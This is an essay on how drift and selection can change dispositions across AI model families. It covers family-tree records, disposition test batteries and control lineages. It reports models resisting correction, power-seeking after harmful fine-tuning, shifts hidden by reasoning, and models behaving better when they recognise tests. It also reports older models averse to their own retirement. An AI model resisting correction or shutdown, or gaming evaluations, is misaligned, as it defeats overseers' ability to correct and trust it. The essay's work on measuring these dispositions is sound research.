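# Testing for Drift and Selection in the Dispositions of AI Model Families

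## Drift, selection and the other causes of change in AI models

Natural selection spreads a trait through a population when the trait helps its carriers leave more offspring. A trait can also spread by luck, through genetic drift, because in any finite population some organisms leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to the trait. Selection and drift can produce the same pattern, and biologists have argued for about a century over how to tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* opens with the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells are mostly pink in some places and mostly yellow or brown in others. Predators might have removed the badly camouflaged snails in each place, or each pink colony might descend from a few founders that happened to be pink. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants become more or less common,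 provides statistical tests for such questions.

Families of AI models change too. A company trains a large language model (a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how text continues) and then derives successors from it by further training, or by reusing its data and methods. The successors often differ from their parent in their dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as accepting or resisting correction or flattering the user. Developers score some dispositions when they decide which model to release. No score for the others enters into any decision to keep, release or copy a model. Changes in these unmeasured dispositions are harder to explain because nobody deliberately chose them. The biologists' tests can help explain these changes only if the biologists' terms have a definite meaning for models.

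### What evolves

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the population that evolves. Developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon these models, or distil them into successors by training new models to imitate them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. The paper classes these steps as development, comparable to the growth of a single animal, rather than evolution.

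| In biology | Among AI models, following Dalla Riva |
| --- | --- |
| Organism | A trained model, its weights frozen at deployment |
| Population | All existing models and their variants |
| Reproduction | Fine-tuning (further training), distillation, training of the next generation |
| Mutation | Changes to the architecture, the mix of data or the training on human feedback |
| Fitness | Performance across many benchmark tasks |
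| Horizontal transfer | Techniques that spread from one laboratory to another |

A generation is one step from a parent model to the models that developers derive from it, and inheritance is whatever passes along that step, including weights, architecture, training recipe and dataset. Dalla Riva argues that such lineages form a Darwinian population when descendants inherit much from their parents, when lineages vary, and when a lineage's chance of leaving descendants rises with its success as a whole model. Because selection acts on the whole model, a developer who keeps a model for its coding ability also keeps its dispositions, which are in the same weights.

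It is safer to measure a model's fitness by its number of descendants, and to treat its benchmark score as one possible cause of that number. Developers may plausibly keep a model because of its benchmark score, but equating the score with fitness assumes that nothing else about the model affects its prospects.

Dalla Riva is also cautious about the analogy, because the standard equations apply only if the environment stays roughly constant, a model's success does not depend much on which rivals are present, and developers pick parents in proportion to their success. Dalla Riva finds these assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market. That seems right, since a commercial family may consist of a flagship, a few smaller versions and a successor released under pressure from a competitor.

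### Drift and the Wright–Fisher model

Philosophers of biology define drift as indiscriminate sampling, using the picture of a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. A large handful will contain the colours in roughly the urn's proportions, but a small one may not. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through John Beatty and Roberta Millstein, a population drifts when heritable differences play no causal part in which individuals reproduce, and undergoes selection when they do. This definition depends only on the process, so it still counts as selection if the fitter variant loses through bad luck. Robert Brandon prefers to define drift by its outcome, as any deviation from the expected numbers through sampling error, but the process definition is the useful one for a question about causes.

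The Wright–Fisher model, which takes its name from the geneticists Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, turns the urn into arithmetic. Take a population of N models in which a share p carries some variant, for instance "resists correction". Each of the N models in the next generation draws a parent at random, with replacement, and copies its variant. The number of carriers then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The expected share in the next generation is p again, so nothing pushes the variant up or down. But each draw is a yes-or-no event with variance p(1−p), and the average of N independent draws has one Nth of that variance:

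variance of the share after one generation = p(1−p)/N

(Genetics textbooks write 2N, because each animal or plant in the standard model carries two copies of a gene.)

If 10 models out of 20 resist correction, the share that resist in the next generation has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.0125. The standard deviation is about 0.11, or a little over two models. About three times in four, the next generation will contain between 8 and 12 resisters. With 2,000 models the standard deviation would be about one percentage point. The fluctuations accumulate because each generation starts where the last one ended. Over many imaginary replays of ten generations with 20 models, the final share would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, and in some replays every model would end up with the same variant, which geneticists call fixation. Rare variants are the most easily lost. If a single model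 in 20 carries one, the chance that it leaves no copy in the next generation is 0.95 to the twentieth power, about 36 per cent.

Real dispositions are usually matters of degree, such as the percentage of trials in which a model gives way, and the same reasoning applies to them. If the models' rates have variance σ², the average rate of N randomly chosen parents has variance σ²/N.

These formulas use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised Wright–Fisher population that would fluctuate as much as the real one. This size may be very small for AI models. If a developer builds every generation on a single parent, the effective size is one, and any heritable quirk of that parent becomes fixed at once.

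Others have already applied the model to the text that AI models learn from. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, derives the same variance for the frequency of words in a corpus that models write and later models learn from, and *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) finds Wright–Fisher behaviour in the samples on which a child model trains. The "individuals" in these studies are words or samples, which can number in the thousands or millions, whereas a family of models has far fewer members.

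Here "drift" means only undirected change that comes from chance in which variants developers sample or copy. People who work with AI systems often say that a model's behaviour has drifted when they mean only that it has changed, whatever the cause. Some use the word for a steady trend, as in work on one-way changes in the metadata of published models. That is nearly the opposite of the biologists' sense, since a steady trend is a reason to doubt that chance alone was at work. Biologists have also used the word in different senses. Wright at one time counted random fluctuations in selection, mutation and migration as drift, until A. J. Cain and J. D. Currey objected in 1963 that grouping these together would prevent any proper analysis of real cases.

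### Four explanations for one change

In an invented family of models, the parent accepts a user's correction in 80 per cent of trials. The developer trains eight sibling runs from it, identical except for the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). The developer then builds the next generation on one of these runs, which accepts correction in 74 per cent of trials. Four different histories could explain the drop.

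| Explanation | Average of the eight siblings | The sibling kept | Why the developer kept it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 80 | 74 | It finished training first |
| Direct selection | 80 | 74 | Testers liked a model that held its ground |
| Indirect selection | 80 | 74 | It had the best coding score, and stubborn runs tend to code better |
| Directed variation | 74 | 74 | Any reason at all |

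Somebody who sees only the parent and the released successor sees 80 and then 74 in every row.

A disposition can drift even under strong selection for something else. If coding ability is unrelated to accepting correction, a developer who keeps the best coder is choosing at random with respect to accepting correction. Training fifty siblings instead of eight does not reduce this drift, because the winner's disposition is still one draw from the full spread among siblings. A similar process in genetics is genetic draft, in which a neutral variant spreads because it happens to sit beside an advantageous mutation. John Gillespie, who proposed the idea, argues that draft depends less on population size than drift does.

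Direct selection can act on a disposition that nobody measured. The testers in the example never scored acceptance of correction, but it affected how much they liked the model, and their liking determined which model survived.

Indirect selection requires a recurring link between the trait a developer selects for and another disposition. If the runs that code well also tend to resist correction in every round, then repeatedly choosing good coders will shift that disposition in the same direction. There is some reason to expect such links in language models. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on maliciously written code made it misbehave broadly, in areas unrelated to programming. This is evidence that traits are linked, but not of selection, because the experiment involved no choice among models.

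In directed variation, change arises before selection acts. Training on human feedback is the obvious source, since it adjusts every sibling model towards answers that raters like, and flattery is a plausible by-product. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a version of this process as Lamarckian evolution, in which individuals pass on what they have learned. In the paper's Darwinian model, where inherited behaviour stays fixed, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the right behaviour is initially rare, because selection can only multiply what already exists. Inherited learning removes this dependence on how common the behaviour is initially. For AI models, this means that a disposition absent from one generation can be universal in the next, which neither drift nor selection can bring about without new variation.

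An identity due to the geneticist George Price gives part of this a precise form. Let z be a parent's score on the disposition, w the number of models that developers derive from it, and Δz the average difference between those models and their parent. With bars for averages over the parents, the change in the family's average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Suppose model A accepts correction in 90 per cent of trials and model B in 70 per cent, and developers derive one model from A and three from B. Exact copying would lower the average from 80 to 75, and this fall of 5 points is the covariance term. If further training also takes 4 points off every child, the average ends at 71, and the extra 4 points are the other term. The equation therefore separates directed variation from everything else, if someone has measured all the parents and children. It does not separate the remaining three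 explanations, because the covariance is −5 points whether developers preferred B for its resistance to correction, for its coding ability, or for no reason connected with either.

### An unscored trait in simulation

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes a simulation, with no real models, in which the correlation between a scored and an unscored trait can be adjusted. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal and a value. The signal is how much the belief helps the model on a test, and the value is how good or bad the belief is for the world. Eicher draws these pairs from a two-dimensional normal distribution with correlation ρ. The simulation picks parents at random, favoring models with higher test scores, and in the simplest version children are exact copies. Value affects reproduction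 only through its correlation with the signal.

With ρ = 0, the mean final value over 50 runs was −0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.120 between runs. This mean is less than two standard errors from zero, but individual runs ended well above or below zero. With ρ = 1, the mean final value was 0.398 ± 0.057. Test scores were roughly 0.39 to 0.43 in both settings, so they could not be used to tell how value had changed.

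Value rises at ρ = 1 because the two numbers on each belief are then identical. The lottery is the same at ρ = 0 and does not use value in either setting, yet value scatters at ρ = 0 and climbs reliably at ρ = 1. Eicher calls the outcome of a related version "drift on a correlated proxy", but a trait that climbs because of its correlation with a scored trait is under indirect selection, not drift. Even at ρ = 0, the lottery increased the share of beliefs that look good on the test and do harm, because selecting for beliefs that look good also selects the harmful ones among them. By Eicher's formula, these beliefs should make up a quarter of the initial pool, and they ended at 0.347 ± 0.052 of the beliefs in the surviving models.

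This is one author's simulation, with discrete beliefs that act independently and a single kind of evaluator. It shows that an unscored trait can behave in both ways under one selection scheme. It includes no data on real models, so it does not estimate ρ for any real disposition.

### Rejecting drift

A statistical test for selection usually takes drift as the null hypothesis and rejects it if the observed change is too large for the Wright–Fisher model. In 1947 Fisher and E. B. Ford rejected drift in the scarlet tiger moth and concluded that selection was responsible. They picked the species because its populations are small, and drift should be strongest in small populations. They found that gene frequencies fluctuated too much for drift, and by similar amounts in small and large populations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Wright replied the next year that disproving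 drift does not prove selection. He also pointed out that Fisher and Ford had given no population sizes for the years with the significant fluctuations. If the moth populations had shrunk in those years, drift could have produced the fluctuations.

The same problem could easily arise with AI models. Suppose that half of the 20 models in a family resist correction, and that all 20 do in the next generation. If each new model had drawn its parent independently, the odds against this would be about a million to one. If developers had derived all 20 from two randomly chosen parents, the odds against it would be only three to one. Or the developers may have changed the training data in a way that made every new model resistant, in which case the drift hypothesis would be false even though no one had selected anything. A rejection means that some assumption of the null model fails. Inferring selection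 also requires evidence on how many models served as parents, how training changed the siblings before anyone chose among them, and whether the models that developers kept differ systematically from those they discarded.

It is just as easy to miss real selection. If resisters have a 10 per cent advantage in leaving descendants, their expected share of a family of 20 rises from 50 to about 52.4 per cent in one generation. That rise is roughly a fifth of the standard deviation that drift produces, too small for any test to detect in a single generation. Yet if the advantage lasted, resisters would eventually take over the family in nearly nine cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten under drift alone. Failing to reject drift in a short, small lineage is therefore very weak evidence that selection is absent.

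### The domestication objection

Some philosophers doubt that evolutionary talk fits AI development at all. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differences in fitness) and that selection will tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is more like domestication. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release, much as breeders control which dogs have puppies. GPT-4, for example, did not bring about its successor by competing in the wild. Breeders have also often selected for meekness and obedience.

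This objection has force against Hendrycks's forecast, because what selection favours depends on who or what is selecting. It does not affect the tests, which concern whether models with some trait leave more descendants than models without it. Selection by breeders is still selection, and Boudry and Friederich agree that human intention in the choosing "makes no difference at all" to whether the process occurs. Domestication may even be the better guide to unmeasured dispositions. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and alter the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich also mention domesticated crops, including potatoes, that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, presumably without any farmer selecting for poison.

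Two of their other observations cause more problems. First, engineers design many of the variants with some idea of what they will do, so directed variation is likely to be common among AI models, whereas geneticists can often treat mutation as random with respect to its effects. Second, companies borrow freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. Dalla Riva treats this borrowing as mostly harmless, arguing that it speeds a population towards the same target without moving the target. It matters more for a statistical test, because two lineages that have absorbed the same training data are not independent observations, and a disposition that entered both with the data can look as though developers had selected it twice.

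## Collecting family trees and repeated measurements of dispositions

Answering almost any question that separates drift from selection, such as whether two lineages were trained on the same data, requires a record of how developers built the models. Biologists who study wild snails have to infer descent from shells and genes, but AI developers could record it directly, because someone sets up every training run. In practice, companies keep most of this information private, and the public record of open models is incomplete on parentage and has almost nothing on dispositions.

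Tests for selection need a family tree that includes the models that left no descendants. They also need measurements of the same dispositions, taken the same way in every generation.

### Fields of the record

The closest published scheme is the Model Atlas. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) represents public models as a graph in which each point is a model and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning. Each point is labelled with the model's weights, behaviour and descriptive data, and each arrow with the training data, settings and type of change. Testing for selection also requires a record of what the developer decided about each model and why. The fields proposed below add this. The example continues the invented family from the previous section, in which a developer trained eight sibling runs and kept one.

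| Field | What goes in it | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents | Every model whose weights, outputs or methods went into this one, with the share of each | Version 1, all of the weights |
| Making | Fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression, with the data, settings and random seed | Fine-tuning on coding data, seed 5 |
| Siblings | Every other model from the same parent and recipe, whatever became of it | Seeds 1 to 8 |
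| Decision | Kept, released, copied or dropped, with the date and the reason the developer gave at the time | Kept on 3 March for its coding |
| Scores in view | Every figure or impression that reached the people deciding | Coding benchmark, running cost, testers' votes |
| Descendants | Number and type of models derived from it | Two fine-tuned models, five compressed copies |
| Dispositions | Readings, with the questions, settings, raw replies and scorer | Accepts correction in 74 per cent of trials |
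| Weights | Where the file is, and a fingerprint that identifies it | Company archive |

Discarded models are the easiest entries to lose from a family tree, and leaving them out changes the calculated shift in the average. In the earlier example of Price's equation, parents A (90 per cent) and B (70 per cent) left one and three exact copies, and the average fell from 80 to 75. A third model, C, might have accepted correction in 95 per cent of trials and been dropped by the developer without any descendants. The average over all three candidates would then be 85, so the fall to the same four descendants would be 10 points, twice what someone would calculate from only the models with descendants. Horwitz and colleagues similarly complain that failed models hold useful information about architecture, data and training, which the field currently throws away.

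The list of scores shows whether a disposition was unmeasured. If a developer tested for flattery and the team glanced at the result before choosing a model, flattery was a scored trait in that generation, even if the release notes don't mention it. Testers' votes belong on the list too.

### Parentage on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify, is the largest public source of family trees. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected descriptive data on 1.86 million models there. Uploaders declare parentage themselves. A fine-tuned model has a tag that begins "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's identifier. Other tags give details such as the licence and languages.

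One tree in the data starts from a Granite language model made by IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. Thirteen of the Granite model's eighteen children are quantizations, copies with the weights stored at lower precision so that they need fewer resources to run. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children. If fitness means number of descendants, the Granite model's fitness depends a good deal on whether quantizations count.

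Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA and measured how alike related models are. They broke the metadata into terms, gave rarer terms more weight and computed the similarity between pairs of models. A parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, so they estimated average similarities from samples. As expected, relatives resembled each other much more than random pairs did. Surprisingly, siblings resembled each other more than a child resembled its parent.

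Random copying errors would make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If the metadata has 100 entries and each child alters 10 of them at random, a child agrees with its parent on 90 entries, but two siblings agree on only about 81, because each has its own errors. If all children instead make the same 10 changes, siblings agree on all 100 entries and still differ from the parent on 10. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes they observed are frequent and directed.

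Some of this may be an artifact of how models are tagged. For an entry with two possible values, siblings agree more often than parent and child only if more than half of the children change it. Nearly every fine-tuned model acquires a tag linking it to its parent, which siblings share by construction and the parent lacks. If the similarity scores included that tag, it explains part of the result. However, Laufer and colleagues found the same general pattern with two other similarity measures and when they compared model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. But about 30 per cent of derived models have cards labelled as automatically generated, and a shared template also makes siblings alike.

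The individual traits also changed mostly in one direction. Parent and child had different licences in about 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded inheritances. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and 94 per cent of the links between licences ran the same way along it. Because they fitted the order to the changes, even random changes would give a figure above 50 per cent, but well below 94. The changes ran from commercial and restrictive licences, such as Google's for its Gemma models, towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's terms. Declared languages narrowed, mostly to English. The declared task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes followed a single ordering.

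Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", but directed variation is the more natural reading, because an uploader picks the licence when creating the child model. Selection cannot be ruled out, however, because the data include only models that somebody chose to publish. None of these traits is a disposition. A researcher can read 320,000 licences in an afternoon because they are labels that people type, but has to run a model to find out whether it accepts correction.

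Much of the family tree is also unrecorded. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30 per cent of models on Hugging Face have a listed parent and fewer than 15 per cent have any reported accuracy figure. They also report that over 60 per cent have no model card, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per cent, so the two groups must have counted differently. The complex-systems newsletter writer manlius points out that a gap in the record need not be a break in descent.

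Researchers can sometimes identify a model's unrecorded parent from its weights, because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reconstructed the published history of five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, except that they classified version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3 when the two were siblings. This kind of error is a problem for a test of selection because it makes a difference within one generation look like a change between generations.

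Horwitz and colleagues also estimate missing test scores. Among 17,500 relatives of the language model Mistral-7B, only 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averaging the scores of a model's five nearest relatives predicted its own score with an average error of about 3 points, compared with 8.5 for a simple baseline. This is good evidence that related models behave similarly. But these estimates are unsuitable for testing drift or selection, because the method assumes the inheritance that such tests are supposed to examine.

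### Merged models and closed models

Developers often merge models by combining the weights of two or more, so a merged model has several parents and the family tree becomes a more general network. Laufer and colleagues left merges out of their similarity analysis for this reason, and they also left out quantizations and adapters (small sets of added weights). In Horwitz and colleagues' data, merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Merged language models in the same data had 30 per cent more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads.

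Price's equation can accommodate merging if each parent is credited with a fraction of the child. Suppose model A accepts correction in 90 per cent of trials and model B in 70 per cent, and a developer merges them in equal parts. Each parent is credited with half a descendant, so the expected score is 80 per cent. If the merged model accepts correction in 84 per cent of trials, the other 4 points count as change introduced by merging. Merging also weakens drift. If each of N children blends two randomly chosen parents equally, the average of the new generation has variance σ²/(2N) instead of σ²/N. Both calculations assume that dispositions blend when weights do, which researchers would have to check for each disposition.

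The Model Atlas does not show distillation, because a distilled model need not contain any of its parent's weights. The public tags also do not connect models that one company trained separately on similar data. Laufer and colleagues count two sizes of Qwen1.5, a language model family from Alibaba, as unrelated because each is a base model. This is probably wrong for dispositions that come from the training data.

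For closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a company's product or programming interface (API), almost every field in the record is blank. Outsiders can see a released model and its name, but not how many siblings it had or which scores led the company to release it over them. They often cannot tell whether it descends from the previous version, since a company may train a new model from scratch and give it the next number. Most existing methods for recovering ancestry need the model's weights. Only the companies can complete the record for their own models, so the first serious tests will probably have to use open models or families that researchers create for the purpose.

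### Kaplan's instrument

A common way to measure a disposition is to ask a model some questions, have another model judge the answers, and report the rate of bad ones. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a rise in that rate from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent between two generations takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Kaplan proposes treating such tests like a laboratory scale, which a careful user checks against itself and against known weights before trusting it. Kaplan uses "drift" to mean any shift in a disposition.

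Each stem is a single question that should reveal one disposition, for example whether the model would accept its operator stopping or modifying it. Each stem has six paraphrases. One battery of 30 stems covers acceptance of oversight, and another of 30 covers self-interest, meaning whether the model declines options that would expand its resources or role beyond what the task needs. Hedged answers count as misaligned. A third battery consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. A separate language model sorts each reply into a category. Its labels matched the reviewers' on 96 per cent of replies that took a clear position.

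Six paraphrases of one question tend to get similar answers, so they provide less information than six different questions. Kaplan therefore computes margins of error by resampling whole stems (a question with all its paraphrases) at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and measuring how much the result varies. These margins are wider and more accurate than if every reply were treated as independent.

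In the null test, each model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions of the models, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95 per cent interval wrongly excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2 to 16 per cent from the scorer, so adding questions improves the measurement far more than using a better scorer.

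The known doses are fine-tuning sets of 6,000 medical questions in which some fraction of the answers gives subtly harmful advice. Kaplan varied the fraction from none to all and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The comparison model is fine-tuned only on correct advice, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training.

Kaplan then gives the smallest shift that the instrument would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5 per cent test plus 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance of detection). With 30 stems, this is about 3 points for a model that gives the aligned answer about 95 per cent of the time. For models with more mixed answers it is 6.5 to 11 points, and halving it takes four times as many stems. When a comparison finds nothing, Kaplan reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains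 the 90 per cent interval. One such comparison gave −1.2 points with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the shift could be as large as 2.9 points. Another gave −4.7 with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3, which is compatible with a fall of 9 points, though many researchers would report both results as "no change".

These limits matter more than the averages for families of models. A minimum detectable shift of 8 points implies a standard error of nearly 3 points on the difference between two models, so identical siblings would still appear to vary by a few points. Unless researchers subtract that noise, they will mistake it for variation that selection could act on. The null test also doesn't measure how much models differ when developers retrain them with a new seed. Kaplan retrained three of the fine-tunes this way. Each pair agreed within its margins, but three pairs are too few to estimate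 the spread.

Kaplan's preliminary run shows that an average over dispositions can hide large changes in some of them. Fully harmful training moved the average over seven dispositions by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16. Kaplan chose those two for the main study and wrote new stems for them, on which self-interest fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick a trait because it moved, so a test for selection should not use the data that suggested the trait.

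### A shift that reasoning concealed

Kaplan mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, though users can switch this off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice. It includes Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, for comparison.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
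| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not run | not run | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the model's behaviour looked unchanged until 90 per cent of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Its internal activations also changed early. When 75 per cent of the data was harmful, a published measure of power-seeking based on those activations had already moved 71 per cent of the way to its final value. That measure is sensitive but not specific to harmful data, since training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

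Even a little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75 per cent dose, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, even though this limit usually cut the model off in mid-thought. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the shift, though less. The model did not appear to be scheming, since misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in under 2 per cent of replies. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. Reasoning also moves every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, but that cannot account for a hidden shift of 30 points.

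The result comes from two small models, with only one training run for most doses. Readings of the same model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points. Even so, the result shows that comparisons between generations must account for reasoning. If a developer measures one generation with long reasoning and the next with short reasoning, a disposition can seem to change when the weights have not changed in that respect, or seem stable when they have. Each generation needs one measurement with reasoning on and another with it off.

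A side result bears more directly on the problem of unmeasured dispositions. Training on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, relative to the unmodified models, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and calls them exploratory. The results fit earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal, and they are a clear case of directed variation, because nobody was choosing among models.

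### Models that recognise tests

Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, measuring its behaviour on such questions shows only how it behaves when tested.

Current models can tell tests from ordinary use to some extent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Each model's best classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model may hold this distinction internally without acting on it. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that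 it was being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each benchmark is.

Test recognition distorts a comparison across generations more than it distorts a single measurement, because the ability to recognise tests seems to grow with model size. In a hypothetical family, every generation resists correction in 20 per cent of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If the parent recognises 30 per cent of the test questions, it will resist in 14 per cent of them. If its successor recognises 60 per cent, it will resist in 8 per cent. The disposition then appears to improve by 6 points, although only the ability to recognise tests has changed, and the apparent improvement could be highly statistically significant.

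Some evidence suggests that the effect is small in practice. In Kaplan's data, the most test-like stems shifted no more than the others. Qwen mentioned testing in its reasoning on 75 per cent of questions after reading 100 harmful examples in its prompt, but that condition produced no shift. Knecht and colleagues, whom Kaplan cites, found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. None of this evidence covers a model that deliberately hides a disposition. Researchers can at least record a recognition score beside each disposition score in every generation, and draw some questions from real use. If they have the weights, they can also try the method of Hua and colleagues, also cited by Kaplan, who trained a model to behave differently under test and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users.

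### Old weights

Researchers often become interested in a disposition only after several model generations have passed. They can still measure it in the older models if somebody kept the weights. Published answers from an old model are a poor substitute because they were given to different questions under different settings.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model that it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this ties the models' survival to Anthropic's, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over. For tests of selection, the larger gap is that the promise does not cover the discarded siblings, so an archive of released models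 contains only those that were selected.

A company can also keep a model's weights without letting people use them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, by early December 2026 the company had retired from its own platforms every Claude model it released before October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available there for 14 months. Anthropic lists the loss of comparative studies among the drawbacks of retiring models. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left them available through the API. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the same arrangement applied to the GPT-5.1 models a month later. Researchers cannot plan a ten-year study around such access. The leading laboratories do not publish the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute's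 *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think tank paper that argues for more open releases.

Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the reasons, which include the model's honesty, its emotional sensitivity and its users' affection for it, and makes no similar promise for later models. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o once after complaints from subscribers. People therefore keep some models because of their character, and this selection means that the old models still open to study are not a random sample of old models.

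A set of tests that depends on a particular API setting will not work the same way on successive generations if the developer removes that setting. Kaplan ran every model at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the replies are), but the API version that Anthropic introduced in October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting. Open models reduce this risk because a researcher can download the weights and run every generation on one machine.

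*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight's 2026 essay for the small research group Anima Labs, gives an example of the comparisons that old models make possible. The group's data indicate that older Claude models are much more averse to their own retirement than newer ones. The essay is unfinished, and Starlight has a strong view about how companies should treat models. Anthropic also tests for such behaviour and describes training models to take a more positive view of retirement, so the disposition is not unmeasured, and directed variation is an obvious candidate explanation for the difference. Published comparisons between successive releases often have the same difficulty.

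### Sealed test batteries

With stored weights, researchers can test past generations on questions written after the developers made their choices, so no developer can have selected on them. Researchers can run, say, five generations on one server with the same questions, settings and scorer. This removes the server differences that Kaplan found. It also makes the scorer's flaws less important, since constant biases apply equally to every generation, though the biases may not stay constant if the generations write in very different styles. Researchers should keep all the replies so that a better scorer can rescore the whole series later.

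Anyone who wants to reuse a test battery has to keep its questions and scores private. Once a score is public, customers and journalists compare models by it, which gives developers a reason to choose the candidate that scores well. Later changes in the disposition may then result from direct selection. Published questions can also end up in training data, which changes the answers without any selection. MacDiarmid and colleagues found, as Kaplan recounts, that safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, while it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

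One workable proposal is for an independent custodian to hold the questions and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered a question. The custodian could retire part of the battery each year and add new stems. Testers would have to run both old and new stems on the same stored weights, because different questions about one disposition give different readings, as the fall from 18 points to 12 in Kaplan's study suggests. Kaplan has published the procedure for generating stems, which helps others write new ones but also lets a developer practise on similar questions.

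Even if the test questions are kept secret, developers may have their own test for the same disposition, so the record needs to list the scores they could see when choosing each model. Testing a closed model through its API also sends every question to the company that built it. Published results can influence later models too. If researchers announce that a family has become harder to correct, its developer may well act on the news in the next generation. Withholding the results would keep the data clean, but that is hard to defend when the finding concerns safety. It is better to publish, note the date, and stop treating the disposition as unmeasured in any generation that the developer chose afterwards.

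## Running model lineages with and without selection

A model family's record shows how far a disposition moved, but not how far it would have moved if nobody had selected among the models. Biologists who breed flies or mice for a trait usually keep control lines, in which they pick each generation's parents at random. AI researchers could run such controls more precisely, because they can restart from exactly the same parent as often as they like and keep every sibling. Nobody appears to have published a full experiment of this kind on a disposition of language models, but several groups have run parts of one, mostly for other reasons.

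### Control lineages

In the invented family, the parent accepts correction in 80 per cent of trials. To build a control lineage, a researcher trains eight sibling runs from this parent, measures each one and picks the next parent at random. The researcher repeats this for five generations in each of perhaps twenty lineages that start from the same model.

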